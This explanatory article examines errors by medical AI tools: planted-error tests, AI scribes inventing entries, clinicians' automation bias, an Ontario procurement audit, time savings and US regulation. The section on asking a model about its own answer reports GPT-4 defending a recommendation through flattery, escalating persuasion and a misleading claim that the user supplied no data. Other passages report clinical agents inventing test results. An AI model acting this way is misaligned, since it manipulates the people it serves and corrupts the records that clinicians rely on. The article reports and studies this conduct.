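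Of the 500 replies, 449 (90 per cent) contained at least one unsupported element, but only 65 (13 per cent) contained something that the authors thought could change a patient's treatment. Most of the rest involved citations that couldn't be verified. The stricter count in the table excludes 78 replies whose only fault was a citation that the software couldn't check because a database request failed.

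| Model | Any unsupported element | Stricter count | Could change treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 50% | 10% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | 64% | 11% |
| GPT-4o | 96% | 78% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 95% | 79% | 15% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 100% | 16% |

Allaf and Ozcan conclude that the overall rate and the rate of clinically serious errors rank the models differently. Their evidence is thin, because only GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 change places, and they are very close on both measures. On the stricter count, the order is the same as for serious errors.

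The gap between the best and worst models shrinks from 27 points to 6, which is too small for a test of this size to measure reliably. The overall rate mostly reflects how models cite. Llama gave 10.8 citations per reply, and the researchers' search found no record of 49 per cent of them. Claude gave 3.0, of which the search failed to find 16 per cent. A clinic that chose Claude for its lower overall rate would get fewer dubious references, but not necessarily safer treatment advice.

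The 13 per cent also depends on how the authors defined "clinically serious". They counted an invented protocol as serious but an invented appliance as a waste of time. Under the other definitions they tried, the figure ranged from 11 to 44 per cent. No outside clinician rated the replies for severity.

### From planted errors to ordinary use

Planted-error tests measure how often a model fails when its input is false. The failure rate in ordinary use also depends on how often people supply false input, which nobody seems to have measured. In the orthodontic audit, serious errors appeared in 27 per cent of replies to questions with an invented element and 2 per cent of replies to the others. Because 45 per cent of the questions contained an invented element, the overall rate was 13 per cent. If only 5 per cent had contained one, the overall rate would have been about 3 per cent. This estimate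 is uncertain because the coding rules counted invented protocols only in replies to questions that contained an invention.

The review *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine* classifies the experiment by Omar and colleagues as unlike real-world use because it relies on intentional misrepresentation. This is a fair criticism of the rates, since doctors rarely write down the name of a nonexistent disease.

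But false information does get into medical records by accident. One AI scribe recorded an inaudible answer as an aspirin allergy, an error that would be hard for a model summarising the record later to detect, because aspirin allergies are real. Planted-error tests may therefore overstate how often models receive false input and understate how hard realistic errors are to spot.

The tests are more useful for comparing models or prompts, since each gets the same false input. Their results also go out of date quickly, and none of these studies includes results for the strongest models of autumn 2026.

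### Warnings and input checks

The wording of an instruction can make the problem better or worse. Omar and colleagues warned models that the input might be wrong, which reduced errors. Asadi and colleagues told models to base their statements on "the visual evidence in the data", a common type of instruction in image tests, and most models then produced mirages 90 to 100 per cent of the time. That instruction implies that there is an image, which adds another false premise.

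Reminders can also help when the input is a harmful order. In another Mount Sinai study, published in September 2026, 20 openly available models received instructions that conflicted with patient safety and had to choose one of four actions. UA.News' *Safety reminders reduced potentially harmful AI choices* gives the example of skipping recommended blood tests to reduce workload. Market Business News' *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study* reports that brief reminders lowered the share of potentially harmful choices from 16.6 to 10.1 per cent, and that 19 of the 20 models improved. These figures aren't comparable with the earlier ones because the study tested whether models follow bad instructions, not whether they accept false facts.

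Many errors remained with both kinds of warning, and ordinary software can prevent some of them more reliably. A program can check that an image has arrived before it sends the question to the model, and ask the user to try again if it hasn't. Chat apps seem to have some protection already, since Asadi and colleagues found that the companies' own apps detected missing images more often than the developer channels did. That advantage disappeared when the prompt said "Number of attachments: 1", so the check has to count the actual files.

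A model can also receive an image that has no effect on its answer. A system can test for this by asking the same question with and without the image and comparing the replies. Asadi and colleagues say that in a companion study on heart images, a system that did this reduced mirages to zero without losing diagnostic accuracy. They don't report a similar result for general-purpose models.

Other systems check the output. *Benchmarking large language model-based agent systems for clinical decision tasks* tested agents on simulated cases, and the agents sometimes invented patients' statements and test results. The original agent did this 728 times, about 3.4 times per case. A second model blocked 532 of these inventions, but the other 196 affected the diagnosis in 70 per cent of cases. An improved agent with extra tools invented details 461 times, and the 94 inventions that got through affected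 the diagnosis in 36 per cent of cases.

Numbers are easier to check because a program can compare them exactly. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* describes a bedside system that rejects any text containing a number it can't trace to the input. This would catch a temperature the model made up, but not one a nurse mistyped.

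## How errors get past the people who check

Errors that software checks miss remain in a draft note until the doctor reads it. Her signature makes the draft part of the patient's record, and later readers will assume she confirmed it. But she may read it too quickly because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with less checking than it needs. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, researchers first described this bias in aviation.

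### From draft to record

In a test, one AI scribe recorded an inaudible answer as an aspirin allergy. If that happened in a clinic, the doctor might remember asking about allergies, see an entry under that heading and sign the note. A year later, an emergency doctor who suspects a heart attack could read the entry and withhold aspirin. He wasn't at the consultation and would have no reason to doubt the entry.

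A London patient's medical record contained a false diagnosis of diabetes. Nolan (2025), in *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses*, describes a healthy man in his mid-twenties who received an invitation to diabetic eye screening, a yearly check for people with diabetes. He had never had diabetes and assumed the letter was an administrative mistake. At a routine blood test the next day, a nurse asked him about the diagnosis, and they looked through his notes together.

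The diagnosis came from a summary by Annie, an AI tool that helps general practices process incoming documents. The summary appeared in his record around the time he went to hospital with severe tonsillitis. It didn't mention the tonsillitis and instead described chest pain and breathlessness, probably from coronary artery disease. The records also listed type 2 diabetes, with drugs and doses, and gave the hospital's address as "Health Hospital", 456 Care Road, Health City.

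Matthew Noble, a doctor speaking for the National Health Service (NHS), called this a "one-off case of human error". He said a staff member had spotted the mistake and was correcting the summary, but got distracted and saved the original version. Another NHS employee told Nolan that such slips are fairly inevitable when an AI system produces completely inaccurate summaries. Both explanations can be true. A person saved the wrong version, but the slip would have been harmless if the AI's summary had been accurate. Reviewers can also notice an error without removing it, so a count of the errors they notice can overstate how many they fix.

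It is harder to accept that the error was a one-off. Noble's explanation covers a single document, and the patient discovered the problem only because he received a screening invitation (Nolan presumes the false entry prompted it). A false entry for heart disease alone might not have led to an invitation, and a patient less sure of his medical history might have gone to the screening without questioning it.

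Once an error is in the record, people and software can copy it. In The Verge's *Google’s healthcare AI made up a body part* (2025), Maulin Shah of the American hospital group Providence describes a note in which someone accidentally recorded a positive cancer result as negative. An AI tool then read the notes and kept repeating the mistake. Each copy makes the error look better supported. A doctor who finds the same result in three notes may think that three people confirmed it, when two of the notes only repeat the other.

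### Why plausible errors are harder to see

A reader can tell from general knowledge that a body temperature of 13.7°C is wrong, but she can catch an invented 37.0°C only by remembering that nobody took the patient's temperature or by checking the recording. The decimal place makes the invented reading harder to catch because it suggests that someone used a thermometer.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to a system more when its output is harder to verify. *For the record*, a review of voice software in clinical documentation, says omissions may be especially hard to catch because the reader has to notice something that isn't there. Many commentators worry that fluent, confident prose makes readers less careful. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this plausible but found no study that tested it directly.

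Experts can also overlook a wrong word that resembles the right one. The basal ganglia are a part of the brain that helps control movement, and the basilar artery supplies blood to the brainstem, but "basilar ganglia" do not exist. Google's May 2024 paper introducing its Med-Gemini medical models, *Advancing Multimodal Medical Capabilities of Gemini*, included a model's report of an "old left basilar ganglia infarct" (an infarct is tissue that has died for lack of blood). Google had chosen the example because the model found something a radiologist had missed. According to The Verge, the paper had more than 50 authors, and medical professionals reviewed it before publication.

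Bryan Moore, a neurologist, noticed the mistake and told Google. The company changed "basilar" to "basal" in its blog post, *Advancing medical AI with Med-Gemini* (Corrado and Barral, 2024), without announcing the correction, and employees told him it was a typo. After Moore criticised the edit publicly, Google restored the original wording and added an explanation. The post now calls "basilar" a common mis-transcription that the model learned from its training data, and says the report's meaning is unchanged. The paper still contained the error when The Verge published its article in 2025.

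Google's explanation is plausible, because the company trained the model on hundreds of thousands of CT scans together with radiologists' reports. If it is right, the people who checked those reports had already missed the mistake. Michael Pencina, chief data scientist at Duke Health, thinks a hallucination is much more likely than a typo. Shah calls the error dangerous, and The Verge notes that doctors typically treat a stroke in the basal ganglia very differently from one in the basilar artery.

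Google didn't directly answer when The Verge asked why nobody had caught the error. One likely reason is that readers who expect "basal ganglia" read the phrase that way, just as people overlook misprints in familiar expressions. The authors probably also cared more about whether the model had found the infarct than about how it named the location. Having fifty readers helps less if they all expect the same words and look for the same thing.

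### Experiments with planted errors

Researchers measure how often reviewers miss errors by planting some and counting how many remain after review. Biro and colleagues did this in 2025 with replies to patients' online messages. According to PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians read 18 messages, each with an AI-drafted reply they could edit before "sending" it. Four of the replies contained errors.

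According to epocrates, a medical reference service, the physicians sent 35 to 45 per cent of the erroneous drafts unedited, and 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians didn't deal with the errors adequately. If 13 to 15 is the range across individual drafts, only 25 to 35 per cent of physicians corrected any given error. Medical Economics reports that all but one physician sent at least one reply containing an error. Yet 75 per cent of the physicians considered the drafts safe. The patients were fictional, so the physicians couldn't draw on the knowledge they would have of their own patients.

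Other experiments test how people respond to wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed was from a new AI product but which the researchers had made up. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

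| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals in which correct AI advice made an accurate decision ten times as likely (presumably measured in odds). Wrong advice reduced their accuracy to well below the baseline. The review also reports that trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong advice more often.

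In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a model's list of possible diagnoses improved the results of less experienced physicians but not those of specialists. Biased answers from the model removed much of that improvement. Less experienced physicians therefore seem to benefit most from AI advice and to be least able to reject it when it is wrong.

These results don't apply directly to clinical notes, because checking a note means comparing it with what happened in the room, not judging an image. A doctor may catch an invented temperature more often than the radiologists caught wrong ratings because she was there, or less often because checking routine text is dull.

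### How many errors remain after signing

If a share $e$ of draft notes contain an error, and reviewers find and fully correct a share $d$ of those notes, the share of signed notes that still contain an error is

$$e(1-d)$$

By a strict standard, about 31 per cent of the drafts in the audit by Fox and colleagues contained an error. If reviewers caught 90 per cent of those drafts, about 3 per cent of signed notes would still contain an error. The 90 per cent figure is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it.

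| Faulty drafts that reviewers correct | Signed notes with an error | Number per 1,000 signed notes |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1.6% | 16 |
| 90% (assumed above) | 3.1% | 31 |
| 80% | 6.2% | 62 |
| 50% | 15.5% | 155 |
| 30% | 21.7% | 217 |

Reducing the detection rate from 90 to 80 per cent doubles the number of errors that remain.

There is some evidence for both high and low detection rates. *For the record* reports that human review reduced the share of speech-recognition notes with clinically significant errors from 63.6 to 7.8 per cent, so reviewers fixed about 88 per cent of the faulty notes. At that rate, just under 4 per cent of signed notes would contain an error. At the rate in Biro and colleagues' simulation, 20 to 23 per cent would.

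Neither rate comes from doctors checking an AI scribe's notes of their own consultations. Speech recognition can produce words that make no sense in context, which are easier to spot than invented details that read naturally. But the physicians in the simulation had no consultation to remember, which may have made errors harder to spot.

The calculation also treats a note as either corrected or not, but the faulty notes in the audit averaged about 1.5 distinct errors. If a reviewer had an independent 90 per cent chance of catching each error, they would fully correct only 81 per cent of the notes that contained two.

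A more accurate AI scribe won't necessarily lead to more accurate signed notes. Suppose a new version halves the share of faulty drafts, from 31 per cent to 15.5. If doctors then check less carefully and catch 80 per cent of the faulty drafts instead of 90, 3.1 per cent of signed notes will contain an error, the same as before. If they catch only 70 per cent, the figure will rise to about 4.7 per cent.

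A doctor who finds a mistake in only one of every fifty drafts may start to skim them, whereas finding one in every three would be good reason to keep looking. Shah gives the example of software that turns a doctor's shorthand for a daily aspirin into plain instructions for the patient. After it has done this correctly many times, he says, the doctor stops reading the patient's version. Jonathan Chen of Stanford compares this to falling asleep in a self-driving car after many safe journeys.

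Both are informed opinions rather than measurements. The mammogram study comes closest to testing the idea, because the radiologists saw ten correct suggestions before any wrong ones. But they all saw the same sequence, so the results can't show whether a longer run of correct suggestions would have made them less careful.

Colleagues' attitudes may matter too. Axios describes a March 2026 paper on service workers who failed to check AI-generated text. The paper's main explanation was that nobody was paying attention to the errors.

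### Asking the model about its own answer

A doctor who doubts a draft might ask the model that wrote it to check it. Researchers from Harvard, MIT and the University of Warwick examined this kind of checking in *GenAI as a Power Persuader*, a study of management consultants. According to Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, 72 Boston Consulting Group employees used GPT-4 to analyse a fictional company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts and classified the persuasive tactics in GPT-4's replies.

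When the consultants questioned a recommendation, GPT-4 produced more statistics and arguments to support it. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* adds that the model gave users large volumes of data and analysis they hadn't requested. If the consultants persisted, it apologised, flattered them and promised transparency, but kept the same conclusion. When they questioned it further, it used a wider mix of appeals to logic, credibility and rapport. In one reply, it apologised for the confusion and then suggested that the user hadn't provided any financial data.

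The logs record what GPT-4 wrote, but are weaker evidence of how it affected the consultants. Hila Lifshitz, one of the researchers, says the "entire human-in-the-loop architecture is compromised". Her colleague Steven Randazzo says people are persuaded or worn down. Walsh gives no figure for how many consultants abandoned a correct view. Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, puts the number of consultants at 244 instead of 72, perhaps because the larger figure includes those who never challenged the model.

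Downes (2026) objects that the researchers used the 2023 version of GPT-4, and that their task may not have a correct answer. If the best investment is debatable, a model that defends its recommendation isn't necessarily defending a mistake. Whether somebody took a patient's temperature is a matter of fact, so the study is only a rough guide to how a model would defend an invented entry.

The experiments with repeated false statements showed that models can also give in too easily. Axios notes that chatbots often make another error after admitting one. A doctor therefore learns little from whether the model defends an entry or apologises for it, and needs to check the transcript or ask the patient.

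### Aids to checking and their cost in time

The most direct evidence on highlighting doubtful answers comes from *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial of 72 physicians with AI training. They worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other group also learned how accurate ChatGPT had been on a benchmark and, for each case, saw a numerical accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light. The rating was an average from three language models of different families.

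Reviewers scored the physicians' reasoning without knowing which group each physician was in. The group with the extra information scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the true benefit could be small. Those physicians received both the traffic light and the benchmark figure, so it's unclear which helped. The score also doesn't measure what share of wrong recommendations the physicians caught.

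Using several model families makes sense because a second copy of the same model may repeat its mistakes. Providence already displays what Shah calls "confabulation alerts" where it uses AI. He would also like one model to check another in real time and hide or flag doubtful text. Chen cautions that such checks are still imperfect. If both models get an entry wrong, the lack of a flag could also encourage a doctor to skip it.

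Explanations from the model are less promising. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that showing a system's reasons doesn't consistently reduce automation bias and can sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. In the study of rare blood diseases, further reasoning by the model didn't undo the harm done by biased answers. An explanation may just give the doctor more text to believe. A link to the transcript, though apparently untested, at least gives the doctor something to check.

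Another option is for the doctor to write her own note before she sees the AI's. Axios describes a Yale study in which first-year medical students revised their own notes using AI drafts. The quality of their notes generally held up, although the AI drafts often left out details such as how long symptoms had lasted. A student who has already recorded the duration won't lose it just because the draft omits it. But a practising doctor who wrote her own note first would lose most of the time that an AI scribe is supposed to save.

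Careful checking takes time. Replaying a 15-minute consultation takes 15 minutes at normal speed, so few doctors will do it routinely. *For the record* cites simulations in which clinicians spent an average of 4.5 minutes editing each draft, which would come to an hour and a half for 20 patients. That saves time only if they would have taken longer to write the notes themselves. According to the review, studies of these systems rarely measure the editing burden.

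*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. In real clinics, staff used few of the drafts and nearly always had to edit them. Many clinicians felt their workload had fallen, but objective measurements of time saved were inconsistent.

*Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports that 75 healthcare professionals in New York used 19.4 per cent of the AI-drafted replies to patients. Better prompts raised usage from 12 to 20 per cent. The system drafted a reply to every message, but 80 per cent of messages never received a response, so staff had extra text to look through for no benefit.

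A Dartmouth study found similar problems in 146,000 conversations between patients and their doctors. Shryock reports in *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one* that the AI drafts were often too long, left out follow-up questions and included irrelevant or inaccurate medical details, so editing them could take more work than they saved. Patient Care Online (2026) reports that a method called TADPOLE reduced the editing by 26 per cent. Shorter and more accurate drafts would give doctors more time to check each statement, unless their employers used the time saved to give them more patients.

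## What safe use in medicine requires

AI scribes can reach clinics before anyone has established that their notes are accurate enough. Ontario's provincial purchasing agency approved 20 vendors to sell scribes to doctors, nurse practitioners and therapists. According to the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026), all 20 vendors' scribes had made errors in the agency's own tests.

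### The Ontario audit

The agency, Supply Ontario, gave every vendor the same two recordings of simulated consultations. The vendors ran them through their scribes and sent back the notes. Medical professionals from two provincial health organisations, OntarioMD and Ontario Health, then judged whether the notes were accurate and complete, and the auditors later reviewed the professionals' comments.

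Nine of the 20 scribes fabricated content, such as referrals for therapy and blood tests that nobody had mentioned. The notes also included "no masses found", although nobody in the recordings discussed masses. Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed. Seventeen missed key details about a patient's mental health in at least one of the two notes, and six of them did so in both. The audit's summary chart shows only those six, so the share of scribes with incomplete notes can be accurately reported as 30 per cent, or as 85 per cent if a gap in one note is enough.

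These figures count vendors, so they don't give an error rate for notes. If each note had an independent 26 per cent chance of containing a fabrication, about nine in 20 vendors would produce at least one fabrication in two notes. But every vendor used the same recordings, and the 12 wrong drugs could all come from one name that was hard to hear. The test may also have made the scribes look more accurate than they are. Vendors signed a statement that they hadn't edited the notes, but nobody watched them produce the notes, so they could have run a recording several times and submitted the best result.

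Accuracy made up little of the score in the purchase, at 20 of 530 points, or about 4 per cent. A vendor's presence in Ontario was worth 159 points, or 30 per cent. A vendor needed 371 points to pass, with no minimum on any single criterion, and could have scored up to 437 with zero for accuracy, system security and bias controls. The approved vendors averaged 405 points, including 12 for accuracy, so the average vendor would have passed without those 12.

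The Auditor General recommended giving accuracy, security and bias more weight and setting minimum scores. Supply Ontario rejected the change in weights, saying they were appropriate when combined with the mandatory requirements in an earlier stage. But vendors only had to declare that they met those requirements. The agency accepted minimum scores for future purchases, which should help more than extra weight would, because a vendor with no points for accuracy could still have passed even if accuracy had counted double.

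The errors arose in tests without real patients, so the audit isn't evidence that they reached anyone's medical record. OntarioMD's guidelines tell doctors to review each note, but it's less clear how much protection this gives. Doctors in experiments often miss planted errors, and the scribes weren't required to make doctors confirm that they had checked a note. Supply Ontario agreed to look into making this confirmation mandatory, which would establish who approved a note, although doctors could still confirm one without reading it.

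The products are also old by the standards of late 2026. The C.D. Howe Institute's *Scaling Up* (2026), a Canadian think tank's summary of a meeting on health AI, notes that the findings apply to tools in use up to the summer of 2025. Newer versions may do better, but the audit that Fox and colleagues released in August 2026 still found errors in nearly a third of notes.

### The case for using scribes

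Doctors want AI scribes because writing notes takes much of their day. When Canada Health Infoway, a publicly funded organisation, offered free one-year licences to up to 10,000 primary care clinicians, more than 6,000 registered within two days. In an independent evaluation, about 90 per cent considered the tool valuable and about 80 per cent reported a significant reduction in mental load. Both figures are self-reported, and self-reports can overstate the time saved.

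Randomised trials give better evidence. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, Lukac and colleagues (2025) assigned 238 physicians to use Microsoft's DAX Copilot, the scribe Nabla, or no scribe for two months. Nabla's users spent 9.5 per cent less time writing notes than physicians without a scribe (95 per cent confidence interval 1.8 to 17.2). The reduction for DAX was 1.7 per cent, too small to distinguish from zero. Physicians used the scribes in about three visits in ten, so regular use might save more time.

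Both groups with scribes also reported somewhat less stress and exhaustion. On a 400-point scale of task load, scores fell by 40 points for DAX users and 32 points for Nabla users compared with the control group, though the interval for Nabla just included zero. The physicians knew whether they had a scribe, which may have influenced their answers, and Lukac and colleagues say larger trials need to confirm these results. Users of both products reported that clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally".

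A second randomised trial gave 66 clinicians at UW Health in Wisconsin access to an AI scribe at different times over 24 weeks, according to Rethinking Clinical Trials. Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* reports that documentation time fell by about 22 minutes a day and exhaustion fell too.

The largest study, *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, 2026), covers 8,581 clinicians, 1,809 of whom received a scribe, at five American academic health systems. It compared changes in working time between clinicians with and without a scribe. For every eight hours of scheduled appointments, those with a scribe spent 16 minutes less on documentation, a reduction of about 10 per cent. They also had one extra visit every two weeks. Their work outside scheduled hours didn't fall significantly.

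Most of these clinicians had chosen to have a scribe, so they may differ from clinicians who don't expect one to help. Clinicians who used a scribe for at least half of their visits saved 27 minutes, but they may have kept using it because it suited their work.

The evidence on burnout is less consistent. In *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, the share of clinicians reporting burnout fell from 51.9 to 38.8 per cent after 30 days with a scribe. That study compared the same clinicians before and after, without a control group, so some of the drop could reflect enthusiasm for a new tool. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* found no significant change in burnout symptoms. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a review that includes 13 studies of scribes, describes the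 certainty of the evidence as limited, partly because two products dominate it.

Rebecca Mishuris, the senior author of the five-centre study, doubts that such modest time savings fully explain the reductions in burnout that other studies have found. In Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use*, she calls for research into how scribes change the way clinicians work. Doctors may find it less tiring to talk to a patient without typing, even if they finish at the same time.

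### The case for restraint

The time savings are so small that careful checking could use them up. For a doctor who sees 20 patients in eight hours, saving 16 minutes comes to 48 seconds per patient. That figure already accounts for whatever checking the clinicians did, but another minute of checking per note would more than cancel it. A hospital that counts on the full saving is therefore assuming that doctors already check enough.

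Employers could also use the time saved to schedule more appointments. Paul Boyer, a psychotherapist at Kaiser Permanente in California, told HealthDay he fears this would leave him with more patients and more notes to correct. He says the company's scribe misses emotional tone, and that with manic patients, how they speak matters more than what they say. Kaiser replied that it doesn't require clinicians to use AI. In the Canadian evaluation, about a fifth of the clinicians who saved time used it to see or take on more patients, or roughly 15 per cent of all those surveyed.

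Raj Ratwani, who studies how people interact with technology at the hospital group MedStar Health, objects that there is no federal safeguard for vetting scribes. Hospitals have to rely largely on vendors' checks. Abridge, which makes Kaiser's scribe, says it tests new versions against old ones and then monitors clinicians' edits, star ratings and comments. But clinicians don't correct or report errors they don't notice, such as an invented temperature, so this monitoring misses the errors that matter most.

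Patients may also lose the choice to refuse AI tools. A participant in the C.D. Howe meeting described a physician who declined to see a patient because the patient had asked him not to use an AI scribe.

### What the two sides disagree about

Some of the disagreement is about how much time clinicians save. Most clinicians in the single-group study reported saving hours each week, but software logs showed that the study's frequent users spent 13.6 fewer minutes a day writing notes, or a little over an hour in a five-day week. The two figures don't cover exactly the same people or tasks, but they suggest that satisfaction surveys are a poor way to measure time.

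The two sides also make different assumptions about how many errors remain after review and whether doctors' own notes contain fewer. A trial could settle both questions by randomly assigning visits to an AI scribe or ordinary note-taking, recording all of them, and having independent reviewers compare the signed notes with the recordings. None of the trials described here did this. Consultant360 reports no loss of note quality at UW Health, but that finding doesn't measure how many entries were invented.

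Even perfect data wouldn't settle how much risk is acceptable, because that depends on values. Participants in the C.D. Howe meeting generally thought Canada risked more by investing too little in health AI than by adopting it widely, provided that safeguards kept pace. Several worked for companies that sell products or advice to health systems, though the group also included public officials and the Auditor General. Someone could accept all their facts and still object that doctors and hospitals receive most of the benefit while patients bear most of the harm. Patients also gain from having a more attentive doctor, but that benefit has to be weighed against a small chance of a false allergy in their records.

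They also disagree about who bears the burden of proof. Ryan Howells, whose firm advises digital health companies, calls federal regulation "the single biggest inhibitor to true clinical innovation". Ratwani wants software tested before it reaches clinicians. Waiting for proof would delay any benefit from scribes, but deploying them first risks giving clinicians software that doesn't help.

### How to judge a particular use

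A general verdict on medical AI is less useful than a judgement of each task. Four things matter: how severe an error would be, how likely someone is to catch it, whether anyone can undo it, and how often current practice goes wrong. A simple formula combines the first three with the error rate:

$$H = e\,(1-d)\,(1-u)\,s$$

Here $H$ is the expected harm per use, $e$ is the share of outputs with a particular error, $d$ is the chance that someone catches the error before acting on it, $u$ is the chance that someone later corrects it before it does harm, and $s$ is the harm if nobody catches or corrects it. The use is an improvement if $H$ is lower than under current practice, or if its other benefits outweigh the extra harm.

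If 300 of 1,000 visit summaries contain a minor error, doctors catch half of them, and someone corrects 90 per cent of the rest in time, 15 harmful errors remain. If one in 1,000 dose calculations is wrong, reviewers catch 90 per cent of those errors, and nobody can undo the rest, 0.1 harmful errors remain per 1,000 calculations. The dose calculator would still do more harm if each of its remaining errors were over 150 times as serious, which is plausible when a dose error is a fatal overdose and a summary error is a wrong date.

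These numbers are invented, and nobody knows most of the real values. The formula is still useful because it shows what a hospital would have to measure. Hospitals should apply it to each type of error separately, since an average can hide a rare but deadly type.

| | Visit summary | Drug dose | Triage decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | Usually low, but high for allergies, drugs and diagnoses | Can be fatal | Can be fatal |
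| Chance of catching it | Reasonable if the doctor was there and reads carefully | Low if the dose looks plausible | Low once the patient has gone home |
| Can it be undone? | Usually, until others act on it | Only before the patient takes the drug | Only if the patient returns in time |
| Current practice | Doctors' own notes | Calculators, prescribing software and pharmacists | Nurses and doctors, often with a protocol |
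| Most defensible use | A draft for the doctor to check | Finding inputs for a calculator | Raising urgency, never lowering it |

#### A visit summary

Visit summaries can at least be compared roughly with current practice. Palm and colleagues found invented content in 31 per cent of an AI scribe's drafts and 20 per cent of physicians' notes. If doctors fully corrected more than about 35 per cent of the faulty drafts, fewer than 20 per cent of the signed notes would contain invented content, a lower rate than in physicians' own notes. In the simulation by Biro and colleagues, physicians may have corrected only 25 to 35 per cent of errors, so it is unclear whether using the scribe would lower the rate.

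The comparison is weak, partly because it treats all invented details as equally harmful. Still, a doctor can reasonably use AI to draft a summary if she reads the draft soon after the visit. She should check allergies, drugs, diagnoses and examination findings first, because mistakes there can do the most damage. If she has no time to read the draft, the comparison no longer supports using it.

#### A drug dose

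Letting a language model calculate a dose on its own is harder to justify. The model might use a blood test from the wrong day, as GLM-4.7 did when it doubled a patient's estimated kidney function. The dose could then be too large, and a nurse who checked only the arithmetic wouldn't notice.

Current practice is a strong alternative, with calculator programs and pharmacists who can question a prescription, but it isn't free of errors. Ratwani describes a doctor who wants to order Tylenol (paracetamol) and has to choose from 30 confusingly similar versions in the record software. A model could help by finding the patient's weight and latest kidney test and showing the date of each. The doctor would confirm them and a program would calculate the dose, so the model would affect it only through inputs the doctor had checked.

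#### A triage decision

Triage means deciding how urgently a patient needs care. A false alarm wastes time and causes worry, but a missed emergency can kill, so a single accuracy figure is a poor guide. Missed cases are also harder to discover. A doctor can check a note by rereading it, but if software tells a patient with early cancer that her pain can wait, the clinic may not find out for months.

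Even GPT-6 Astra missed 44 per cent of the pancreatic cancers in Van Oyen's test, so software shouldn't be able to lower a patient's priority without a clinician's decision. Letting it only raise priority on its own is safer, because a patient whose illness it misses keeps the priority the nurse assigned.

Even this cautious arrangement can produce many false alarms. If 50 of a clinic's 1,000 callers are seriously ill and the software wrongly escalates 28 per cent of the rest, it will flag 266 people who could have waited. If these people fill the urgent appointments, the sickest patients could wait longer. A clinic would need to measure its own false-alarm rate before relying on the arrangement.

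### Rules on software and notice

The US federal government certifies electronic health record software. The programme is voluntary, but healthcare providers need certified software to avoid cuts to their payments from Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people. In December 2025 the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the certification programme, proposed removing 34 of the 60 certification criteria.

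ONC published a narrower final rule, known as HTI-5, on 28 October 2026. National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* reports that it removes 14 criteria, revises seven and leaves 39 unchanged. It takes effect on 28 December 2026, with some changes following on 1 January 2027. Two of the revisions bear on errors:

- Developers of certified software no longer have to supply "model cards", which describe how an AI tool that advises clinicians was designed and tested, or meet the associated risk-management requirements.
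- Developers can declare that they followed safety-enhanced design, without reporting the results of tests with users.

ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) argues that removing burdensome requirements will give developers more time for clinicians' needs and increase competition. According to HealthDay, regulators also said that few clinicians had looked at the model cards. The American Hospital Association had asked ONC to keep the cards because hospitals struggle to assess AI tools whose workings they can't see. The staff who buy software might need the cards more than doctors do, so low use by doctors doesn't show that they were useless. But a card that describes a tool's design wouldn't reveal an invented entry in a particular note. The requirement also concerned tools that advise clinicians, so removing it probably changes little for AI scribes that only write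 notes.

State laws deal with AI scribes more directly. Rhode Island's law took effect on 22 June 2026, according to Nixon Peabody's *Rhode Island joins the wave of states regulating AI in healthcare* (2026). JUCM, an urgent-care journal, describes it as the first state law aimed specifically at scribes. Providers must tell patients when they use one, offer a way to opt out, and check the note for accuracy. Data Protection Report's *Rhode Island's new AI and healthcare privacy law* (2026) notes that the duty to notify doesn't cover other uses of AI, such as reading X-rays.

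Louisiana requires professionals to tell patients aloud before recording any part of a visit for AI transcription. The law has been in force since 1 August, and licensing boards can discipline those who don't comply, according to the Louisiana Legislature's *Résumé Digest Act 649 (HB 475)* (2026). Since January 2026, Texas has required practitioners to disclose in writing when they use AI in diagnosis or treatment, according to JD Supra's *New Year, New AI Rules*. The Texas rule may cover AI scribes, depending on whether writing the note counts as part of treatment.

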